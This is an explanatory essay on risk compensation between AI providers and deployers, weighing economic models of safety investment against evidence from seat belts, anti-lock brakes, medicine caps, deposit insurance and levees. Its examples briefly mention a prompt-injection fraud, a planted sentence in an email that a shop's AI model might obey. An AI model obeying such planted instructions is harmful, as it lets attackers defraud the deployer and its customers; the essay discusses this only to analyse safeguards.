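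An offset of more than 100% is also possible if the firm cannot buy protection in small amounts. For example, its only option might be a monitoring service that provides two units of protection and costs $10,000 a year. Without any built-in safeguard, the firm subscribes, and the chance of a leak is about 1.4%. The provider then raises x to 1.5. The chance of a leak would now be 0.3% with the service and 2.2% without it. That reduction is worth about $9,600 to the firm, which is less than the service costs, so the firm cancels. Its patients end up at greater risk than before the provider improved the model. Keeping the service would have saved the patients another $9,600, so its combined benefit to the firm and the patients exceeded its cost. Many deployer safeguards, such as employing a security engineer, are similarly hard to buy in part.

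Mistakes about x have a similar effect. Suppose the provider raises x from 0 to 1, but the firm believes it has risen to 2. The firm cuts its own protection to 0.3 units and expects a 1% chance of a leak, but the true chance is about 2.7%. If the provider had done nothing, the chance would have stayed at 1%. As long as a deployer has protection of its own left to cut, each unit by which it overestimates the built-in safeguard multiplies the risk by 2.7, so it is important that providers describe their safeguards accurately.

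The example and the published models below treat the firm's cost of protection, c, as fixed, so a firm that stops protecting itself for five years can start again at the old cost. But c will be higher if the firm's staff have left or forgotten how to do the work. If c has doubled to $10,000 by the time the provider withdraws its safeguard, the chance of a leak will settle at 2% instead of the original 1%. Because a model with a fixed c cannot represent a loss of skill, its reassuring results apply only to effort.

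### When both layers must fail, and when either is enough

Because exp(−(x + y)) equals exp(−x) times exp(−y), the exponential formula describes a system in which a leak occurs only when the model's protection and the firm's protection both fail, and the two fail independently. The planted sentence in the courier's email is an example, since the model must obey it and the shop's screen must miss it.

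When harm occurs only if both the provider's and the deployer's safeguards fail, the two are substitutes, and close ones when the provider's safeguards are good. If the model fails in 10% of attacks, each percentage point the deployer cuts from its own failure rate prevents harm in 0.1% of attacks. If the provider cuts the model's failure rate to 1%, the same improvement prevents harm in only 0.01% of attacks, so the value of the deployer's care falls by 90%.

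Other protections guard against separate failures, either of which is enough to cause the harm. A patient misses her appointment if the assistant tells her the wrong time, and she also misses it if the firm's booking system loses the entry. If the model errs with probability f and the booking system with probability g, she misses it with probability

f + g − fg.

Reducing g by one percentage point now prevents 1 − f points of harm. When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that figure rises from 0.90 to 0.99 points, so the deployer's care becomes 10% more valuable. A dependable booking system helps only patients who have the right time, and a better model gives more patients the right time.

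These protections are weak complements. If a model is already right nine times in ten, making it perfect can raise the value of the deployer's care by at most a ninth. The effect is much larger for unreliable models. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 5% would make the booking system's reliability almost twice as valuable, so a deployer that has just begun to use AI for a difficult task might respond to a better model by taking more care. Where the harms add up, as when one fraud uses a planted sentence and another uses a false claim about a kettle, the two protections don't affect each other's value.

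Many deployer safeguards protect against several kinds of failure, so a deployer that drops one because one of its uses has become less important loses the other uses too. Suppose that the shop faces 20 attempted frauds a year through planted sentences and 8 through false claims, and that a member of staff who reviews refunds catches half of each. She stops 14 frauds. After the provider's training eliminates nine-tenths of the planted-sentence frauds, she stops only 5, and the shop may decide to give her other work. If it does, 10 frauds a year succeed, compared with 14 before the model improved, so the shop is better off overall. But successful false claims, which the provider's training does not prevent, double from 4 to 8.

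### Competing firms that share one model

Tsoy reaches much the same result as the leak example, but with a far more detailed model of the market. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice to customers who ask about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much data, n, to collect for safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, decides how much safety data of its own, k, to add, and finally decides how much to produce. Tsoy works backwards from the last step, so each party's choice takes into account how the others will respond.

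A firm's protection depends on its effective amount of safety data, k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general data carry over to the firm's task. Accidents become rarer as this total grows, but each further example helps less than the one before. The firm therefore adds data until another example costs as much as it saves. That happens at a fixed total, k_m, which is higher when accidents cost the firm more and lower when data are expensive. Its own contribution is

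k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

For example, suppose k_m = 100 and ρ = 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they are worth as much to each firm as 50 of its own, and each firm collects the other 50. If the provider collects 10,000, the firms collect none. If it collects 40,000, the firms still collect none, but their protection rises to 200.

Tsoy correctly concludes that although firms cut back as the provider invests, their total protection never falls. But it also doesn't rise until the firms have stopped investing altogether. If a rule made the provider collect 6,400 examples instead of 2,500, each firm would cut its contribution from 50 to 20, and everyone's protection would stay at 100. The benefit would be less work for the firms. The provider would collect 3,900 more examples, while a hundred firms would collect 3,000 fewer in total, and a thousand firms would collect 30,000 fewer.

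The provider bears no direct loss when accidents happen, but it has an incentive to invest because a firm that needs less data of its own will pay more for access. Since one provider's data serve every firm, the reward grows with the number of firms, and in a large enough market the provider invests so much that the firms invest nothing. Past that point, further investment by the provider does make the product safer. The provider may still invest less than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest too much in safety by the same measure, since a firm with lower accident costs takes sales from its rivals.

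All of this depends on adding k and n^ρ, which implies that a firm can replace any shortfall in the provider's work with its own, in any quantity and at a constant price. The exact way accidents decline matters much less. Tsoy shows that the result holds for any cost curve that falls at a diminishing rate. The additive assumption is reasonable for more training data of the same kind, but it poorly describes the monitoring service, which a firm must buy whole or not at all, and a weakness that only the provider can fix.

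Tsoy also considers a model with several safety properties, such as avoiding toxic language and refusing to give unqualified advice. Firms then cut back only on the properties that the provider improves, so better provider training against toxic language reduces their work on toxic language but not their work on advice. This agrees with the view that providers and deployers have different jobs, to the extent that deployers can train for each property separately. The model doesn't cover safeguards that serve several purposes, such as the shop's refund reviewer.

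In another extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for part of the accidents. If a regulator merely divides the existing losses between the provider and the firms, safety investment does not change, because the provider negotiates with the firm over both the fee and the firm's safety investment, and recovers its part of the losses through a higher fee. In the leak example, the deployer's share of the loss determines the outcome because the rest falls on patients, who can't negotiate with the deployer for more care.

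Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors whose frequency declines smoothly with more training data. The c/(sL) formula gives a rough idea of how much this leaves out. If the booking firm could cause $1 billion of damage but would be bankrupt after paying $1 million, it would protect itself as if the damage were $1 million. It would accept a 0.5% chance of the damage each year, an expected loss of $5 million, nearly all of it to other people. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would aim for a 0.0005% chance. Displacement that raised the risk within this range could do great harm, and a deployer that made up every shortfall by its own standards would not prevent it.

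### When the provider relies on the deployer

Deployers can also protect a product so dependably that the provider does less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this possibility with a provider, which they call the generalist, and a deployer that adapts the model to one field, which they call the specialist. The provider brings the model's safety to a level u, and the deployer then raises it to v. The finished product earns revenue of r for each unit of final safety, and the provider receives a fraction δ of that revenue. In the simplest version, which leaves out performance, the two sides' profits are

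provider: δrv − c₀u²

deployer: (1 − δ)rv − c₁(v − u)².

The squares make each further unit of safety more expensive than the last, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive. The deployer pays only for the part that it adds, v − u. If it raises v slightly, it earns (1 − δ)r per unit and pays 2c₁(v − u) per unit, so it stops when

v − u = (1 − δ)r / (2c₁).

The provider's contribution u does not appear on the right-hand side, so without regulation the deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the provider contributes. A stronger built-in safeguard therefore displaces none of the deployer's own safety. In Tsoy's model and in the leak example, by contrast, the deployer cut its own contribution by one unit for each unit the provider added.

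The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what safety is worth. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises linearly with safety, so an extra unit of safety adds the same revenue however safe the model already is. In the other two models, protection has diminishing returns because a product that rarely fails has few failures left to prevent. Diminishing returns seem more plausible where safety means fewer accidents of a known kind. Linear revenue might suit a market in which customers pay for each additional certificate or guarantee. None of these models contains evidence about which assumption fits deployers better.

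If a law sets a minimum safety level θ for the finished product, and the deployer would otherwise fall short of it, the deployer must add θ − u, where u is the safety that the provider contributes. Each unit the provider contributes therefore reduces the deployer's work by one unit. In the revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues compare the provider's model to a base camp from which the deployer climbs. If the law requires the deployer to reach a certain height, the provider can set up the camp lower down and leave more of the safety work to the deployer.

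A safety floor imposed only on the deployer can make the product less safe than it would be without a law. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two sides split the revenue equally. Without a law, the provider contributes 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. The provider earns half of that, less its safety cost of 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the deployer to reach 0.49, the provider can contribute nothing and still earn 0.245. Its revenue falls by only 0.005, and it saves the full 0.0625. The provider therefore withdraws its 0.25, the deployer adds only 0.24 more than before, and final safety falls to 0.49.

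The table applies the same calculation to other floors.

| Legal floor | Provider contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 on the deployer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 on the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 on the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 on the provider and 1.00 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

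With these figures, a floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the provider would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. A floor of 0.60 raises safety, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the deployer in business, and the deployer earns zero profit. When the law sets suitable floors for both sides, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25, up from 0.1875 without a law. Both sides gain because the law binds each to invest more, which neither could trust the other to do on a promise alone.

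These figures are only illustrative, but backfiring does not depend on them. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the deployer backfires under any revenue split that gives both sides a share. A weak floor is one at or below the safety level the market would have reached without it. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider takes a larger share of revenue. In the revised version, the firms also invest in performance, and the effect persists unless safety and performance raise each other's costs too much. The model does not include fine-tuning that damages the provider's safeguards, which Laufer and colleagues mention as a possibility but leave for later work.

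In 2026 they published a version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer describes it in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* and reports the same two findings, that weak rules for deployers alone can backfire and that well-calibrated rules for both sides can help both. His example is a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries against clinical standards but cannot easily find weaknesses in the underlying model. He says the economic model covers one strategic mechanism and does not measure the effect of any existing law. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, a provider might cut measures such as third-party safety audits. A deployer could hardly replace those, so the real loss might exceed any in the table, where a unit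 of safety counts the same whichever side provides it.

### Why only one of the models backfires

Tsoy also examines a floor on the safety of finished products and finds that it does not backfire. A floor at or below k_m changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model, which simplifies costs and does not represent competition and bargaining directly.

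The two models differ in when deployers start to make up for what the provider leaves undone. In Tsoy's model, firms do this with or without a law, so a weak floor gives the provider no new assurance and no reason to change its plans. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer does this only once the law requires it, and only then can the provider rely on the deployer.

The timing of pricing also affects the provider's incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it has done little safety work, each firm must spend more on data and will pay less for access, so the provider bears part of the cost it shifts to its customers. Laufer and colleagues instead fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so their provider can leave the deployer with more work and still collect the same share.

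Which of these models better fits the AI market probably depends on the deployer. A bank that negotiates its own contract can ask for a lower price if it has to do more of the testing. A shop with four employees accepts standard terms, and a provider that did less safety work would not have to compensate it, although the shop might switch providers. If so, weak rules on deployers are most likely to backfire when the deployers are small.

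The economic models also predict different behavior from deployers when no law binds them. If Tsoy is right, a firm that moves to a safer AI model would cut its own safety work until its total protection returned to its previous level, and a firm that moves to an open-weight model with only basic safety training would collect more safety data itself. Under Laufer and colleagues' assumptions, neither firm would change its own safety work. Records of firms' safety spending before and after such a move would help decide between these predictions.

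## Evidence from cars, medicine caps and other safety devices

Economists have conflicting theories about whether people take less care when others protect them better. Since the 1970s, they have tried to settle the question with data on car drivers. A few have studied parents who keep medicines or cigarette lighters at home.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the driver's choice in a form that goes back to Sam Peltzman. A driver picks a speed s, and decides whether to buy an airbag, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

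V(s) − Pr · L − (price of the airbag).

V(s) is the value to a driver of the time she saves at speed s, Pr is the chance of an accident that injures her, and L is her loss if she is injured. An airbag lowers her expected loss from injury at every speed, so driving faster adds less to that loss. The theory doesn't predict how much faster she will go. She might keep her old speed and take the whole benefit as safety, speed up until she is as likely to be hurt as before, or speed up so much that she is more likely to be hurt.

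Some invented yearly figures show why it matters who gets hurt.

| Speed | Value of time saved | Her expected injury cost, no airbag | Her expected injury cost, airbag | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | $0 | $300 | $180 | $60 |
| 60 mph | $200 | $450 | $270 | $100 |
| 70 mph | $300 | $600 | $360 | $160 |

The driver does best at 60 mph without an airbag and at 70 mph with one. Her expected injury cost falls from $450 to $360, but it would have fallen to $270 if she had stayed at 60 mph, so she loses half of the benefit by speeding up. Her airbag doesn't protect other people, and their expected harm rises from $100 to $160. Total harm falls by $30, from $550 to $520, instead of the $180 it would have fallen at 60 mph, so her faster driving offsets 83% of the total benefit. This is why many researchers count deaths outside the car. Seat belts don't protect cyclists,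 so if belts make drivers reckless, more cyclists should die.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman compared national road deaths before and after the rules took effect, allowing for economic conditions and other influences. The result he put forward most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that the rules protected people in cars, but that more deaths among people outside them offset this benefit (Robertson, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, 1977).

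Peltzman was more guarded about the cause. The summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, calls the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". A single national data series cannot easily show more, because much else changed on American roads in the same years.

Other researchers soon got different results. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no offset. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to estimate that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians,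 motorcyclists and cyclists per mile, whereas Peltzman's explanation requires them to have killed more.

Robertson controlled for the type and age of the vehicle, which may not be enough. Winston and colleagues point out that if careful drivers are the ones who buy new cars, a researcher will credit the safety features with preventing accidents that those drivers would have avoided anyway. That bias would make the rules look more effective than they were and would also lower the count of pedestrians hit. Even so, a finding of no effect is weak evidence that safety devices achieve nothing if it disappears when another economist uses richer data in the same model.

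### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can make many comparisons instead of one. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) combines the dates of these laws with records of belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

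In a simple comparison of states, those where more people wore seat belts had more traffic deaths, both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav think this is because people buckle up when the roads are dangerous. To correct for this, they compared each state with itself over time, then used only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws. The second step assumes that the date of a law had little to do with how dangerous that state's roads had become.

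After both corrections, a 1% rise in belt use was associated with about 0.13% fewer deaths among people in cars. Deaths among people outside cars fell by an estimated 0.04%, which Cohen and Einav could not distinguish from zero. A smaller dataset on accident numbers, from 17 states over six years, also showed no sign of more reckless driving. Cohen and Einav reproduced the positive link between belt use and deaths that had led two earlier researchers to accept risk compensation, but it disappeared after the corrections. One of those researchers was Garbacz, who had rejected Peltzman's result in 1985.

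A finding of "no significant effect" can be consistent with a large effect if the data are noisy. The margin of error on the 0.04% figure allows for a rise of up to about 0.2% in deaths outside vehicles. Roughly 35,000 people a year died in vehicles during this period, and 5,000 outside them. A 1% rise in belt use would therefore save about 47 people a year in vehicles and, at worst, cause about 10 more deaths outside them. In that case, reckless driving would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved.

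Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal estimate was 5,536. They found no evidence that people who buckle up hit more pedestrians, as would happen if belts made drivers take more risks. The shortfall may instead arise because cautious people obey a new law first, and they had the fewest crashes, so belts had fewer deaths to prevent among them.

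Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, give more weight to behavior. They contrast crash tests and studies of police reports, which find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, with studies of whole states, which find a reduction of about 10%. They argue that the first group of methods ignores changes in driving and looks only at people who have already crashed, so it can't count the crashes that never happened. This is a good objection, but the size of the contrast is partly due to a difference in units. Suppose a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, half of all occupants wear one, and nobody drives differently. Each 1% rise in belt use would then reduce deaths in cars by about 0.29%. Cohen and Einav's 0.13% is a little under half of that, which leaves a real gap to explain, but a much smaller one than the gap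 between 45% and 10%.

The main result has held up. Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, using 22 more years of data and a newer statistical method. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists their work as a successful replication. Laws that let the police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

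### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

A seat belt protects only someone who fastens it. Airbags work without anyone having to decide to use them each time, and so do anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Both are therefore more like a safeguard that a provider builds into a model.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, German researchers tested anti-lock brakes on taxis in Munich. Their hypothesis came from the theory of risk homeostasis, according to which each person accepts a fixed level of risk and adjusts her driving until she reaches it. If the theory is right, better brakes cannot reduce accidents in the long run, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without the brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars.

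The two groups crashed equally often, as the theory predicts, but they had different kinds of crash. The crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so total harm probably fell.

An equal number of crashes also doesn't prove that drivers became less careful. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and among women in cars with anti-lock brakes, including people who knew how the brakes worked. It suggests that younger men may be physically better able to use them. Someone who can't press the pedal hard enough gets no benefit from the device, however carefully they drive. There is also some direct evidence of reduced care. Winston and colleagues cite a review by Smiley (2000), which reports that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left a shorter gap to the vehicle in front.

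How much drivers adapt to a safety device may depend on whether they notice it. They can feel anti-lock brakes working, but an airbag does nothing until they crash. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared the two devices among taxi drivers at a time when researchers still knew little about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt.

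Winston and colleagues surveyed 1,307 ordinary drivers in Washington State and matched them with official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Married drivers, drivers with some college education and those whose insurers gave a discount were more likely to have an airbag, while drivers with bad records were no more likely than others to buy either device. The researchers conclude that safety-conscious people tend to buy these devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, so the researchers infer that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips.

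There are too few data to support that inference. Before weighting, the sample contained 646 accidents, only 16 of which caused an evident injury or worse. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues estimate that airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. They compare this with a government prediction of up to 40% and conclude that there was considerable offsetting. But elsewhere in the paper they give the government's prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Their estimate implies no offset if compared with the first figure and an offset of about half if compared with the second. The standard error is so large that the true effect could be zero or the full 40%.

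The collision figures also don't support the claim that airbags make people drive more aggressively. An airbag can't prevent a collision, so if people with airbags drove more aggressively, they should have had more collisions. The estimate suggests they had fewer, though it is also imprecise. The study didn't measure how people drove.

The evidence from insurance records is disputed. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, found that injury claims rose on car models after manufacturers added airbags. In 2003, Hoffer and Harless questioned that result because the data included rental cars.

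Maheshri and Winston restate the 2006 finding more cautiously: riskier driving "appeared to offset" the potential benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. They also cite their own 2025 work on driver-assistance technology. Manufacturers introduced the technology on some versions of a car before other, otherwise identical versions, so comparing them is fairer than surveying people who chose their own equipment. They say even modest automation can reduce accidents and deaths, so drivers do not cancel the whole benefit.

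### Caps on some bottles and not on others

Suppose a parent keeps ten bottles of medicine in a locked high cupboard to protect her toddler, and five of them start to come with caps he can't open. The lock now prevents about half as much harm but is just as much trouble, so she stops using it. He can then get into the other five bottles. The kitchenware shop faced the same choice over the employee who reviewed refunds.

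The economist Kip Viscusi thought that something like this happened after 1972, when US regulators required protective caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. He found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and an upward shift in the number of children who swallowed painkillers of all kinds. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he called the general phenomenon a "lulling effect". Besides the spillover to unprotected bottles, he pointed to parents who overestimate what a cap can do. Some may also leave the cap off because it is hard to open.

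Viscusi also doubted more generally that the rules of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees household products in the United States, had made people safer. He found no clear evidence that they had in national accident figures or in the CPSC's own injury data on particular products. But he conceded that he could not separate the effect of the cap rule from other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

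That concession matters because the caps arrived at almost the same time as a limit on the number of tablets in a package. Between 1972 and 1975, the number of children under five who swallowed aspirin by accident fell by 41%, and reported deaths fell by 63%. Viscusi's finding of no effect fits these figures only if most of the fall would have happened without the caps. The smaller packages might account for some of it. The rise in painkiller poisonings could also have happened without parents becoming less careful, if families bought more of the other painkillers.

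CPSC staff judged the caps much more favorably. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The estimate accounts for the general decline in accidental deaths of children and for changes in how much of each medicine people used. However, the CPSC was evaluating its own rule. Its estimate also covers only medicines that had the caps, while Viscusi's most distinctive claim is about medicines that did not, so both could be right.

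A rough calculation suggests that the caps still saved lives overall. The CPSC repeated the estimate of 700 lives saved in *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), some two decades after the rules began, which works out to about 35 lives a year. According to the same statement, 55 children under five died of accidental poisoning with medicines or household chemicals in 1989. To cancel the saving, parental carelessness due to the caps would have had to cause about 35 deaths a year, nearly two-thirds of the 1989 toll. More children probably died each year in the 1970s, which leaves somewhat more room for an offset. It is quite possible that carelessness offset part of the saving, or that it mainly caused poisonings that children survived.

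Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) later tested part of the mechanism directly in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*. They gave 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The participants correctly believed that the lighters were safer, and there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. So a safety device can change what people believe, and perhaps how careful they are, without misleading them.

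### How large the offsets were

Experts disagree about what this literature shows. Winston and colleagues write that most tests of car safety policies have found offsetting behavior, but they also report that O'Neill and Williams (1998) considered the idea repeatedly refuted and deserving of little credence. Some of the disagreement is about the size of the effect. A taxi driver who follows the car ahead a little more closely is compensating for better brakes, but the brakes may prevent much more harm than her closer following adds.

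| Device | Size of offset | Quality of design | Did total harm rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s car safety rules | Full for Peltzman; little or none for Garbacz | Weak: national trends, and the result depends on the data | No; unchanged or lower |
| Seat-belt laws | None detected outside the car; at most about a fifth of lives saved | Strong: many states, different dates, later replication | No; it fell |
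| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Possibly full for the number of crashes, smaller for severity | Strong on assignment, but one group of professional drivers | Probably not |
| Airbags and anti-lock brakes, Washington State | Anywhere from none to full | Weak: 16 accidents with evident injuries | Unclear |
| Child-resistant caps | Full or more for Viscusi; partial at most if the CPSC is right | Weak: other measures arrived at the same time | Probably not for deaths; unclear for poisonings |

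The better-designed studies tend to show smaller or less harmful offsets. Medicine caps are the only device for which there is a serious case that people ended up worse off, and Viscusi, who made that case, could not isolate the cause.

### From a driver to a company

Drivers who take less care usually do so gradually and without much thought, perhaps by braking a little later. Much of a company's care consists of software, contracts and staff, which a manager can cut quickly. The kitchenware shop, for example, could cancel its screen for planted instructions in an afternoon. Companies may therefore make larger and more sudden cuts than the studies of drivers suggest.

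A driver also risks her own life, and the caution that protects her helps protect pedestrians. A company that deploys an AI product may lose little or nothing when the product harms a stranger, so customers and bystanders cannot rely on the company's self-interest to protect them. Like the booking firm that bore only 5% of the damage, the company may never have taken any precautions that it could cut back. A parent differs from both the driver and the company, since she risks harm to her child rather than herself but would hardly regard that harm as somebody else's loss.

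The Munich taxi drivers probably resemble a business more closely than anyone else in these studies. They drove for a living, so a quicker trip could mean more money, and their crash rate did not fall. But they risked injury, which a company does not, and their brakes worked the same way every day, whereas a provider can alter a model after a deployer has adjusted to it. However, a firm that still tests the model can measure the change more accurately than any driver could.

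## Evidence from banks, flood protection and computer security

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws creating funds to repay depositors of failed banks. Most were farming states with many small banks. Some banks could join a fund and others could not, so economists can compare banks that gained this protection with neighbouring banks that did not. Flood defences and cloud computing also offer evidence of how households, developers and companies respond when somebody else protects them.

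### Banks whose depositors stopped watching

A depositor who could lose her savings has a reason to find out how her bank lends. Suppose she has $1,000 to deposit and can choose between two banks. The cautious bank pays 3% interest and never fails. The riskier bank pays 5% but has a 4% chance of failing within the year, in which case she gets no interest and loses half her deposit. On average she would earn $30 at the cautious bank and $28 at the riskier one, so she chooses the cautious one. If a fund guarantees her $1,000 deposit, her average earnings at the riskier bank rise to $48, so she moves her money there. The cautious bank must then take more risk or lose customers.

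Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, looked for this pattern in the records of 9,027 state-chartered banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920. The Supreme Court had ruled that national banks could not join the state funds. The two economists could therefore compare insured banks with national banks in the same states, and use nearby states without a fund to allow for anything that affected all state-chartered banks. They estimate that insurance brought a bank about 31% more deposits and 25% more loans than it would otherwise have had. Insured banks also left themselves less room for error. Their ratio of cash to assets fell by 3.5%, and their ratio of capital to assets by 2.6%. (Capital is the owners' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.)

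Insurance changed depositors' behavior too. They moved money out of uninsured banks that had lent heavily or held a lot of foreclosed property, and into those with more capital. At insured banks, the same warning signs had almost no effect on where people put their money.

A delay in two states strengthens the case that the funds caused this. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed laws in 1909 that never came into operation, and their funds opened only in 1911 and 1916, under new laws. If some other change in those states had drawn money to state-chartered banks, deposits should have jumped in 1909, but they did not jump until the funds opened.

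Insurance let banks take more risk, but only if borrowers wanted money for risky projects. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because the First World War cut the world's supply, and farmers borrowed to plant more. Differences in crop price increases across counties explain between a third and two-thirds of the effect of insurance. An economist studying a decade without a boom might have concluded that insurance did little harm. A survey of AI deployers could similarly understate any harm from built-in safeguards if it took place while most of their products only answered questions, before they had agents that could spend money.

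Prices collapsed after 1920, and the funds were far too small. All the systems suspended operations during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every one except Texas's. Member banks financed the funds, so sound banks paid for other banks' failures. Many sound banks left by converting to national charters, and the funds then had to rely on weaker ones. Deposits and loans at insured banks grew faster than at uninsured state banks during the boom and then shrank much further. In this case, total harm very probably rose.

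Not all the research agrees. Calomiris and Jaremski report that Felipe Aldunate found that insured banks gained deposits but took no more risk. He compared three pairs of states a year before and a year after insurance began. Calomiris and Jaremski suspect his sample was too small. His short window may also matter, since they found that the effects on deposits, loans and capital grew over several years. Insured banks in Kansas failed more often during the 1920s, but partly because riskier banks had chosen to join. Kansas made membership voluntary, and the banks that stayed out already had more capital in 1908 than those that joined.

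A deployer is like the bank, and its customers are like the depositors. If business customers stop asking how a product handles hostile emails once they know it runs on a well-known model, a careless deployer loses fewer sales. Its loss share falls, so it has less reason to pay for care. The studies of drivers were unlikely to detect this route to displacement. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for banks, because a built-in safeguard does not repay customers whose data leak, so they still have some reason to ask questions.

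### Supervisors who watch instead

In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where interest rates were deregulated and institutions were weak. The effect also tended to be stronger where insurance covered more of depositors' money.

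Cross-country comparisons can mislead because a government may introduce deposit insurance when its banks are already in trouble, which makes the insurance appear to have caused the trouble. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2012), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, reduced this problem by using the coverage that each country already had in 2003. They followed 4,109 publicly traded banks in 96 countries through the ordinary years of 2004 to 2006 and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk than banks elsewhere in the ordinary years but were safer during the crisis, presumably because depositors who expect to be repaid don't rush to withdraw their money.

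Over all six years, the harmful effect was larger than the helpful one. That comparison depends on how much a government values stability at different times. A bank that takes extra risk in a quiet year may never fail, while a run during a crisis can destroy several banks at once. Anginer and colleagues also cite studies in which insurance made banks safer overall, including one of its adoption in the European Union. Cross-country research therefore supports the claim that insurance encourages risk-taking more firmly than the claim that it does more harm than good.

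The effect of deposit insurance also depended on supervision. In the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis*, Demirgüç-Kunt describes an index of bank supervisors' power to step in early, for example by replacing a bank's managers. In countries that scored well, insurance increased banks' risk-taking less in ordinary years and steadied them more during the crisis. Calomiris and Jaremski found that insured American banks of the 1910s also had rules, including a minimum ratio of capital to deposits, but the banks stayed close to the minimum and the rules often failed to keep them solvent. Insured depositors stop monitoring their banks, and the harm this does depends on whether someone competent monitors the banks instead.

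### Building and insuring behind a levee

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it, resembles a built-in safeguard more closely than deposit insurance does, because it makes harm rarer but doesn't compensate anyone who suffers it. A levee designed for a 50-year flood, which has a 2% chance of happening in any year, will not hold back a 100-year flood. Once water gets over or through the levee, it can do as much damage as it would have without the levee, or more.

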